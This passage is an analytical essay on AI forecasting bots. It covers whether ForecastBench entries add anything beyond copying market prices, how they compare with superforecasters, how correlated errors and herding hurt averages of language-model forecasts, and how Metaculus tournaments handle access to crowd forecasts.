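Two entries came close. A system that the company Cassi entered in May 2026 beat the due-date price by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus reports these p-values without correcting for multiple comparisons because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention in July because it ranked first on many of the same questions. Choosing the best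 of hundreds of entries and then testing it on the same data makes its p-value too small.

Dominus also measured what the price was worth to ForecastBench's own models, which answered the same questions with and without it. In 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, the price typically added about 16 points on the Brier Index. This scale, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced, turns a Brier score into a number from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

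Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than that, and 68.1 with it.

Sixteen points is far more than a bot with good search would gain. The AIA Forecaster's gain from seeing the price is worth less than two points on this scale. Models without search gain more because the price reflects months of news they haven't seen. The 16-point gain is also larger than that of similar models in July 2024, when seeing the price typically improved their Brier scores by 0.033. A rise from 51.5 to 68.1 is equivalent to a Brier improvement of about 0.13. Dominus does not explain the difference, but later questions may have depended more on events after the models' training.

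Like GPT-4.5, several outside entries often matched the market. In the leaderboard's top 30, an anonymous entry called red-lizard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the due-date price or the freeze value. The share was 58% for blue-turtle and between 41% and 47% for several others. But some of these matches must be coincidences, because half of the questions had prices near 0% or 100%, and when a price is 1%, a bot that did its own research may well answer 1% too. A better measure of copying would cover only questions with prices between, say, 20% and 80%.

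### Which price could the bots copy?

The Copier Line itself is the index that a bot would get by copying the price and adding nothing. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast with the due-date price on the same question. It then adds the average squared error of that price over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August. Dominus found that the freeze value's score was worse by 0.0076. A bot that copied the freeze value would therefore get

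(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9

Copying the due-date price would give (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

Dominus treats 70.9 as the score of a bot that adds nothing, arguing that no participant saw the due-date price. This can't be right for every bot. Dominus concedes elsewhere in the article that a bot with tools can look up the latest price just before it submits. The Forecasting Research Institute also told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the due-date price because those entries have tools.

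A bot with search should be measured against 72.3. On the August leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored at or below 70.9, and 239 scored at or below 72.3. The 35 entries between those two scores seem to have improved on the price, but a bot could reach the same scores by copying a newer price.

The choice of baseline price would have mattered for the top AI system in April. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters outscored it on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3 at the time, slightly better than the system. Copying the freeze value would have scored about 74.8, slightly worse than the system, if the gap between the two copying scores was the same as in August.

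By August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Cassi's lead over a bot that copies the market price is 5.7 points if the bot uses the older price and 4.3 if it uses the newer one. The superforecasters' lead is 4.7 points with the older price and 3.3 with the newer. Their forecasts date from 2024, but their score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because ForecastBench added harder questions. This lowered everyone's index, so only scores from the same day are comparable.

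### Have bots caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of parity on a test of how surprising the observed gap would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data therefore cannot separate these systems from the superforecasters, but they do not show equal accuracy, since a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

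The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also noted that its superforecasts date from 2024, so the comparison needs a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects in part that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI has overtaken superforecasters at their best. But most users of forecasts can't hire a team of superforecasters, so comparing AI with superforecasters who worked mostly alone is still informative.

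A more basic problem is that the two sides answered different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. On market questions, the leaderboard compares them by how far each side beat the market price on its own questions. That comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets.

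Dominus tested whether the superforecasters looked good only because they had more uncertain markets. The average entry did better against the price on uncertain markets than on nearly certain ones, and this effect was twice as large as the superforecasters' lead. But adjusting for it, using the pattern among the stronger entries, changed their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. It is harder to check whether prices were easier to beat in 2024 than in 2026, because superforecasters have answered only one round.

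Good Judgment suspects that the top systems are repackaging market prices, but its superforecasters may have done the same. All 90 market questions in their set came with the freeze value, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying cannot explain a lead over the newest price. Cassi and the superforecasters both appear to have such a lead, although neither lead is certain.

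Database questions have no crowd forecasts, so the bots' results on them are further evidence that bots can do more than copy. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The institute cautions that such questions suit language models, because looking up data and working out base rates helps answer them. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are similar. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If many are like that, doing well on market questions is weaker evidence that a forecaster, human or bot, can judge unusual events.

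### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment's main outside evidence is a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, superforecasters and the market on interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

Copying the market price would explain the tie, and the system's stated reliance on market trackers makes copying plausible. But before the September 2025 meeting, the system's forecast dropped below 90%, lower than the market's, so it was not simply repeating the price. A regression weight could in principle show whether the system added anything to the price, but about fourteen decisions are too few for a useful estimate, and the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

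The evidence for the superforecasters is better here. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes earlier Financial Times analysis in which the superforecasters beat the futures market on these decisions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 up to the time of writing. Good Judgment adds that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

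It then argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers could never resist such a swing. This claim is too strong, because a bot that gives the price a weight of 0.5 and keeps its own estimate steady moves only half as far as the market. Researchers could test whether bots do this in a crisis, but the Financial Times comparison began after the 2023 collapse.

### Waiting for a new human round

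The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had not published any results by early December. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but the ForecastBench evidence for this is the July announcement, which used human forecasts from 2024.

Metaculus has a more recent comparison in which people and bots answered the same questions. In Wilson's results for summer 2026, the professional forecasters' small lead over the ten best bots was not significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Hatch argues that Metaculus's professionals are not equivalent to Good Judgment's superforecasters. Even so, the Metaculus comparison is better evidence than ForecastBench's that bots are close to skilled human forecasters,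 because it needs no extrapolation from 2024. It does not measure what either group adds to a market price.

A new ForecastBench round could measure what a bot adds to the price it saw if both sides answer the same questions on the same day and the organisers save the market price at the time of each forecast. If they save only an older price, a forecaster who looks up the current one will again appear to have information that the market price lacks.

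## Shared errors and herding among bots that read the same forecasts

A bot that moves towards a good market price usually becomes more accurate. But when ten bots move towards the same price, each can improve while their average gets worse, because averaging cancels errors that differ between bots but not an error in the price they all read. This matters to developers who average several models and to readers who treat agreement among ten bots as ten independent opinions.

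### What a shared anchor costs

Suppose a crowd forecast is typically ten percentage points away from the best probability anyone could have given at the time, and a bot that hasn't seen the crowd forecast is typically about 14 points away. In units of 100 squared percentage points, the crowd's error has a variance of 1 and each bot's error has a variance of 2. Assume for now that all these errors are independent and have no consistent direction.

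Each bot now sees the crowd forecast and gives it a weight of 0.7:

anchored bot's error = 0.7 × crowd's error + 0.3 × bot's own error

When independent errors are combined, their variances add after each is multiplied by the square of its weight. One anchored bot therefore has an error variance of 0.7² × 1 + 0.3² × 2 = 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67, compared with 2 for a blind bot. The ideal weight for a single bot, two thirds instead of 0.7, would give practically the same result.

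Averaging ten blind bots reduces the variance to 2/10 = 0.20, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging ten anchored bots shrinks only the 0.18, leaving a variance of 0.49 + 0.018 = 0.51. That is about two and a half times the variance of the blind average, even though a single anchored bot has about a third of the variance of a single blind one. Even the average of a thousand anchored bots would have a variance of about 0.49, because they all share the crowd's error.

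Late combination, which keeps the crowd forecast from the bots and adds it once at the end, is better. The average of the bots' blind forecasts has a variance of 0.20 and the crowd forecast has a variance of 1, so the best mixture gives five sixths of the weight to the bots and one sixth to the crowd. Its variance is (5/6)² × 0.20 + (1/6)² × 1 ≈ 0.17.

An average of anchored bots gives the crowd forecast a weight of 0.7, however many bots there are. That is close to the ideal weight of two thirds for a single bot, but the ideal falls to one sixth for a group of ten, so the group's average relies too heavily on the crowd.

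Real bots share models and news, so their own errors will not be independent. If any two bots' own errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten blind bots has a variance of 2 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.10. The anchored average then has a variance of 0.49 + 0.09 × 1.10 = 0.59, and late combination has a variance of 1.10 / (1 + 1.10) = 0.52.

| Forecast | Error variance, bots' own errors independent | Error variance, correlation of 0.5 |
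|---|---|---|
| One blind bot | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One anchored bot | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of ten blind bots | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Average of ten anchored bots | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Ten blind bots, crowd added once at the end | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Anchoring makes the group's forecast worse when the bots' errors are independent, but improves it when the errors are correlated enough. With ten bots and these variances, the break-even correlation is about 0.19. Late combination does better than anchoring in both columns. With the right weight it can't do worse, because the combiner could always choose 0.7, which matches anchoring.

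The best weight for the crowd depends on how correlated the bots' errors are, which a developer can misjudge. A developer who assumes independent errors and gives the crowd a weight of one sixth gets a variance of 0.79 if the correlation is actually 0.5, which is worse than the anchored average. Splitting the weight equally between the crowd and the bots' average is safer. The variance is then 0.30 with independent errors and about 0.52 with correlated ones, lower than with anchoring in both cases.

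The advantage of late combination also shrinks if the bots tend to make the same mistakes as the crowd, as they might after reading the same newspapers. If the correlation is 0.3 between the crowd's error and each bot's own, and still 0.5 between bots, late combination has a variance of 0.74 and anchoring 0.77, a difference that hardly justifies rebuilding a bot.

A shared anchor has another drawback that the variances do not show. Suppose the price is off by 20 points because it is out of date or because somebody moved it with a few large trades. Every anchored bot moves by 14 points, and so does their average, however many bots there are. With a late weight of one sixth, the combined forecast moves by about three points.

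Bot makers have little reason to care about this, because a tournament scores each maker's own bot, and for that bot 0.67 is much better than 2. A platform that wants a good average would prefer that makers not use the crowd forecast.

### Counting the crowd twice

Averaging the mean of the ten anchored forecasts with the crowd forecast increases the variance, even though mixing in a good crowd forecast usually helps, because the crowd already has a weight of 0.7 in that mean. An equal mixture raises the weight to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the variance to 0.73 with independent errors or 0.75 with correlated ones.

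At this point, a developer does best to subtract some of the crowd forecast from the bots' average. Suppose the crowd is at 60% and the anchored bots average 57%. If the bots put a weight of 0.7 on the crowd, their own view must have averaged (57 − 0.7 × 60) / 0.3 = 50%. If the bots are independent, the best combination of 50% and 60% is about 52%, which is further from the crowd than the anchored average. In practice, few developers would know the weight well enough to do this. If it were 0.8, the same two numbers would imply that the bots' own view averaged 45%.

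Pushing an average towards 0 or 1, often called extremizing, can be a less visible form of the same mistake. There is a good argument for it when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds and each finds a different fact that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds to get about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, so the plain average of 70% is too cautious.

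But if the three bots are at 70% because they all found a market trading at 70 cents, they share one piece of evidence, which the price already reflects. If 70% was right, extremizing only makes the forecast too confident. The bot maker in the spring tournament who blamed crowd blending and extremizing for "correlated biases" may have had this problem.

Douven notes that averaging forecasts in log odds, a mild form of extremizing, is ideal only if the forecasters are well calibrated and their judgements are independent given the outcome. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training, a plain average of ten commercial models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.312, and the log-odds average did worse, at 0.360. Shared errors may have contributed to the log-odds average's worse score, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models were already far too confident, so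 any method that made their forecasts more extreme would have done badly.

### How often language models are wrong together

Different language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same one of its three wrong answers 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

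When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers taking the same exam would agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong, which is more than chance predicts. And if the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, which would affect the best models most. The study is good evidence that using models from different companies does not make their errors independent, but it doesn't provide a correlation for the calculation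 above.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 resolved Metaculus questions without search or a crowd forecast. The models' errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because errors on the same event share the same outcome, which makes them correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people forecast each one by drawing separate random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors and the random numbers contribute 0.083 to each, so the correlation is 0.25 / 0.333 = 0.75, almost as high as the 0.77 for the three models. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations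 of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but takes that range from earlier research. A fair comparison would use the correlation between Metaculus users' errors on the same 568 questions.

In Spiro's results, all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

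Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, let copies of a language model trade with one another. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was correct, and each saw the current price before trading. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent forecasters, where N is the number of copies and ρ the correlation:

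effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Consistent with this, markets of 5 to 40 copies answered between 66% and 70% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

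Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This stage raised the correlation between copies of one open model from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. These results are strong for quiz questions, but the questions covered popular misconceptions, where one would expect models to fail together. The copies also chose between only two answers, so the correlation could be lower when they give probabilities.

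Other kinds of models also produce correlated forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines models used to forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States, which fell into a few families with nearly identical errors. Combining them brought a 34% improvement, compared with the 97% expected from unbiased models with uncorrelated errors.

### Which bots are worth adding to a team

For an average of forecasts, the benefit of combining is easy to calculate. On any question,

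squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

where the spread is also an average of squares. This explains the earlier example. Anchoring cut the average member's squared error from 2.00 to 0.67, a gain of 1.33, but with independent errors it also cut the spread from 1.80 to 0.16, a loss of 1.64. When the blind bots' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they had a spread of only 0.90 to begin with, so anchoring could not destroy as much as it gained.

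Adding random noise to every forecast increases both the spread and the members' errors, and in expectation makes the average worse, so the formula is not a reason to create disagreement. Douven gives a similar warning, and prefers to ask whether a model's errors have a low correlation with those of the others.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. The forecasts could come from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Mantic's own fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b. The best of the 101 combinations they allowed had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

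They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. Without Grok, the best team scored about 1.7 points lower per question, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The drop was 0.6 without the fine-tuned model and less than 0.1 without Gemini or GPT-5. Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of Gemini and GPT-5, which were nearly interchangeable.

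The idea is plausible, but the 1.7-point difference could easily depend on a handful of outcomes. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions both to choose the best team and to measure its score, and they give no confidence intervals.

Douven's evidence for diversity is weaker than it looks. A regression that learned how to weight 15 models scored 0.241 on the 94 newer questions, against 0.313 for their plain average. Its weights correlated at 0.48 with the independence of each model's errors and hardly at all with accuracy. Douven concludes that the regression improves on the average by combining models whose errors offset each other, and points to a formula with only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, that scored 0.243. But that formula only produces probabilities between 27% and 73%, and a constant 50% scores 0.25, so most of the improvement over the plain average probably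 came from being less confident.

Bot makers have taken up the idea anyway. In a summary of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus advises them to average three to seven runs from different model families and rates the evidence for this as strong. It calls Grok and fine-tuned models useful additions because their errors differ from other models'. One bot that follows this approach, nostreambot, finished 11th in spring 2026, the highest of any open-source entry. Its maker included Grok for its low correlation with the other models, but the bot also uses Grok for some of its research, so part of the benefit could come from the different articles Grok finds.

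The spring survey doesn't support the advice, though it is too small to refute it. Among 41 bots, Metaculus found no clear link between combining several models and the peer score (r = −0.10, p = 0.54).

An easier way to seek diversity is to give copies of one model different instructions. When Begin and colleagues assigned their ten traders roles such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Metaculus's informal tests of multiple personalities found little or no improvement, and one prize-winning bot maker called them a mistake.

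### Why larger bot teams did worse in spring 2026

Metaculus also tested how many bots a team should have. It ranked the bots in the spring 2026 tournament on one set of questions, formed teams from the top of the ranking, and compared each team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points per question. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points, and the team of four did best. Results got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

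Correlated errors can explain why the improvement stopped so early. If equally good bots have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging in a second bot cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.5, half the reduction possible with any number of bots. The next eight bring it down to 1.1. But correlation alone can't explain why performance declined after ten bots, because in this calculation adding another equally good bot never makes the average worse.

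The decline must have another cause, most obviously that larger teams contained weaker bots. Metaculus filled the teams in order of rank, so the eleventh member was usually worse than the tenth, and the hundredth much worse. The largest teams also included Metaculus's own bots, which made up more than a third of the field. These bots shared a prompt, and most used the same news service. So many similar forecasts can pull the median away from the forecasts of a few better bots.

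Even the improvement from one bot to ten is uncertain. In its main comparison, Metaculus estimated that the ten-bot team was 1.25 points behind the professionals, with an interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, which includes the best single bot's score. A better test of team size would draw many random teams from bots of similar skill, so that adding a member didn't also lower the average skill.

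### Did the bots share a price, a model or the news?

None of these results shows how much retrieved crowd forecasts contribute to shared errors. A retrieved price can make bots' errors similar. In the example with independent bots, two anchored bots have an error correlation of 0.49 / 0.67 = 0.73, all of it from the crowd forecast. That is about the same as the 0.70 that Begin and colleagues found among copies of one model, so a high correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

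The quiz markets come closest to separating shared errors from herding. Copies of Llama that answered alone, without seeing a price, had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 in the markets. Most of the correlation was therefore present without a price. Any increase was small and might come from the price, but the markets differed from the solo runs in other ways, and some included traders the researchers had told to bet against the truth.

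Spiro's models saw neither prices nor news, so any errors they shared came from their training or from the questions. Aitchison and colleagues did the research once and gave all five models the same text. If that text quoted a market at 30 cents, Grok might have differed from the other four because it was trained differently or because it gave that price less weight. In the Metaculus tournament, the bots differed in everything at once.

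*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models herded when they all read the same evidence but not when each was given different evidence. It recommends that researchers report how much their bots' evidence overlaps as well as how different the models are. This is sensible, but counting shared articles would not be enough, because two bots can read different articles that quote the same Polymarket price.

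In a simple, direct experiment, researchers would give ten different models a fixed set of articles for each question and run each model with and without the crowd forecast. They would then compare the scores of three forecasts: the average of the anchored forecasts, the average of the blind ones, and the blind average with the crowd forecast added once at the end. ForecastBench already ran 17 models with and without the crowd forecast in July 2024, so a first attempt could calculate these scores from existing forecasts on 76 questions.

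### How herds form

Besides reading numbers from outside the group, bots can follow one another, as people do. The classic explanation of this herding comes from two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Both show that sensible people can all make the same wrong choice.

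In a simple model, people decide in turn whether the answer to a question is yes or no, and both are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

The first person follows their clue and says yes. The second person also says yes, and would have said no with a "no" clue, so everyone can work out that both clues pointed to yes. The third person has a "no" clue. Each "yes" clue multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3 and a "no" clue multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds are

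7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

or 70% in favour of yes. The third person is right to ignore their own clue and say yes. But they would have said yes with either clue, so their choice tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. Economists call this an informational cascade.

The cascade is wrong whenever the clues that started it were wrong. The two people who start one both have misleading clues about 16% of the time (0.09 / 0.58, excluding pairs whose clues disagree and cancel out), so even a queue of a thousand people would choose wrongly in about one case in six. If 101 people voted by their own clues without watching one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

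In Banerjee's version, people choose among many options and some have no information of their own, but those who have some also abandon it to follow the others.

### Probabilities reveal more than choices

Cascades are much harder to start among forecasters because they publish probabilities. If the same three people had the same clues but published probabilities, the first would publish 70%. The second would combine that with another "yes" clue and publish 84%. The third, who has a "no" clue, would publish 70%. Others could infer the third clue from that drop, whereas the third person's choice had concealed it. If everyone continued this way, the latest forecast would always reflect all the clues so far.

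For this to work, readers have to know what each forecaster had already seen. The third forecast, 70%, already includes everything the first two forecasters knew. A bot that treats the three forecasts as independent would multiply their odds and arrive at 97%. Even a plain average, 75%, gives the first two clues too much weight.

Copying also hides information. If a fourth bot publishes 70%, nobody can tell whether it found no new evidence or found some and stayed with the number it saw. A community prediction or market price is even harder to interpret, because readers see one number and not the sequence of forecasts or trades behind it.

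Markets have some protection against cascades, even though each trade is only a decision to buy or sell, because agreeing with earlier traders costs more as they become more confident. The cascade model has no such increase. In the example, a price of 84 cents would give the third person a reason to sell, because after seeing the "no" clue they think the contract is worth 70 cents.

### Does seeing others' estimates make a crowd worse?

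The best-known experiment on this is *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about topics such as Swiss geography and crime, and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some students saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and some saw no estimates.

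The estimates of the students who saw other estimates moved closer together, but their average did not become noticeably more accurate. These students also became more confident. Because the range of estimates narrowed, the truth was more often near the edge of the range, which would mislead an outsider who used the range to judge the uncertainty.

The groups in the study by Lorenz's team lost diversity without a matching gain in collective accuracy. This is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't mean the groups became less accurate. Farrell (2011) objected in *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* that the students' individual estimates had improved after they saw other people's. Lorenz's team replied that individuals can improve while the group develops tunnel vision. Both can be right, as the ten anchored bots show.

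Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on who sees whose estimates. When each person saw a few others' estimates and nobody was especially prominent, the group's average became more accurate, partly because people with better estimates changed them less. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards it and was more likely to become less accurate.

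Bots that all retrieve the same Polymarket price resemble the second arrangement, except that the central person in the experiment was an ordinary participant, whereas a busy market is usually more accurate than the bots that read it. That makes following the market less dangerous. The risk is greater when the bots all follow a thin market or a commentator whom search engines happen to rank first.

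A team can also do well when its members see one another's forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals on Metaculus could see and discuss their colleagues' forecasts, and they still finished slightly ahead of the bots. They might have done better or worse in isolation, but nobody tested that.

### When bots feed the number they read

Suppose the crowd forecast includes bots that copy it. Fifty people and fifty bots all forecast an event at 30%, and the platform publishes the average. News arrives and the people move to 60%, but the bots keep submitting the published number, so the average rises only to 45%. The bots copy that, and the average rises to 52.5%, then to about 56%. It eventually approaches 60%, but the bots have slowed it down without contributing any information, and a reader would think the number reflected the judgment of a hundred forecasters.

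A median can stop moving altogether if most forecasters copy it. If 51 of 101 forecasters submit the published median, it stays the same whatever the other 50 submit. Giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does, might make this worse, because a bot can resubmit its forecast every hour and most people won't.

A bot that uses a market's price as its forecast has no reason to trade in that market, so it can't hold the price in place. A feedback loop would have to run between markets. Suppose a bot sees 60 cents on Polymarket and 50 cents on Manifold, and buys on Manifold until the price there is also 60. Another bot finds both markets, treats their agreement as independent confirmation, and raises its own forecast to 69% by multiplying the two odds of 3 to 2. If it trades on that forecast, it pushes both prices higher.

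Such trading usually helps because it carries information from a busy market to a quiet one. The danger is that people then treat the quiet market as a separate opinion. Begin and colleagues note that Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all support automated traders. They propose that platforms track the effective number of independent forecasters and consider asking which models the traders use. The correlation would be hard to measure among real traders because they don't all answer the same fifty questions.

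### Do bots count in the Metaculus community prediction?

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the platform leaves bots out of all its aggregates by default, and a question that includes them shows "Include Bots" in its sidebar. A bot that retrieves an ordinary community prediction is therefore not reading other bots' submissions directly. It should still check the sidebar, because the "community" on a question that includes bots may be mostly bots.

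In September 2025, lsabor (2025), a contributor to Metaculus's code, proposed changing the default to include bots on all new questions. Another contributor pointed out that if the change also applied to open questions, Metaculus would first have to remove the practice forecasts that bot makers had submitted. The published discussion ends without a decision, and the FAQ lists exclusion as the default.

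Excluding bot accounts from a crowd forecast removes only the bots' direct influence. People who forecast on Metaculus can still ask a language model for its opinion and submit something close to it under their own names, and they can read market prices that bots have helped to set.

Spiro looked for the influence of language models on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Between just before that month and early February 2023, the community predictions moved towards what language models would forecast, but mostly because the later predictions and the models' forecasts were both closer to the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for this, a ten-point gap between the models and the community was associated with a movement of 0.2 points towards the models (interval −0.3 to 0.7).

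This is weak evidence that the community prediction is free of such influence. Spiro estimates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The test also covered about two months of ChatGPT use, before the program could search the web, and used later models' forecasts to represent the advice people might have received at the time. A repeat on questions from 2026 would be much more informative, provided Metaculus users recorded when they consulted a model.

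## What tournaments and benchmarks hide, allow or supply

Metaculus excludes bots' forecasts from its community prediction by default, but bots can read that prediction once it is public. Organisers of forecasting competitions can hide crowd forecasts from bots, let bots use any they find, or supply them to every bot. Organisers mostly control access to the forecasts they hold and don't forbid bots to use others.

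Metaculus calls its benchmark, FutureEval, "guaranteed leak-proof" because nobody knows the answers when the bots forecast. The outcomes can't leak, but other people's forecasts of the same events are often public.

### Metaculus's bot tournaments

In its first bot tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus opened five to ten yes/no questions each day and closed them 24 hours later. It hid the community prediction while each question was open and scored only the forecast standing at the close. Only bots could forecast on these questions, so the community prediction would have been an aggregate of bot forecasts, and hiding it stopped the bots from following one another.

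The rules were much looser about crowd forecasts elsewhere. A bot could use anything generally available to human forecasters, including "publicly available forecasts on questions found on other platforms or on Metaculus itself". For example, it could look up a Polymarket price or the visible community prediction on a similar Metaculus question.

Metaculus was stricter about the bots' owners. An owner's personal forecast could not influence the bot's, and an owner could not look at the bot's forecast on an open question and then change the bot. For example, if a bot forecast 80% and a market price was 30%, the bot's code could compare the two and lower the forecast to 40%, but the owner could not respond to the gap by editing the prompt until the bot answered 40%.

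Some of the best bots used this freedom. In Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* for 2025, four of the ten prize winners who answered a survey said their bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. Mantic, the company with the best bot apart from Metaculus's own, listed "external forecasts" among its data sources.

A crowd forecast can also influence a bot that never retrieves one. Metaculus reports that the student or hobbyist who won the next quarter's tournament compared the bot's forecasts with the community prediction on about 35 questions at a time during development. This comparison gives a developer feedback before the questions resolve. But if the developer keeps the changes that bring the bot closer to the crowd, the bot may pick up the crowd's habits, including its mistakes, and this influence won't appear in its search logs.

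The basic rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* ban human involvement, require a comment explaining each forecast, and limit each user to one bot that can win prizes. They do not mention public forecasts. Permission to use them seems to have continued, because Metaculus asked that season's entrants whether their bots checked similar questions or markets, and then published advice from bot makers who recommended it.

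The time that bots have to answer has changed much more.

| Tournament | Time open to bots | Time open to professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Spring 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3 days |

In spring 2026, Metaculus opened one question every two hours so that bots would have to forecast at all times of day and night. The 90-minute window for each question also makes the competition fairer, because all the bots have access to roughly the same prices. When questions stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted, a bot that ran just before the close could use almost a day more of news and price changes than one that ran at the opening. But a short window doesn't stop bots from looking up the price in a market that has been trading for months.

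### Why the professionals forecast in private

Metaculus also pays a group of professional forecasters to answer about a hundred of the bots' questions each season. It keeps the professionals' tournament private until the end so that bots can't copy their forecasts.

In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last 90 minutes. By then the professionals had done most of their research and discussed the question with one another in the comments. A bot that could see their forecasts could copy them just by taking the median.

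Such a bot would appear to be exactly as good as the professionals. For an event that happens, Metaculus compares the two teams with the formula

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

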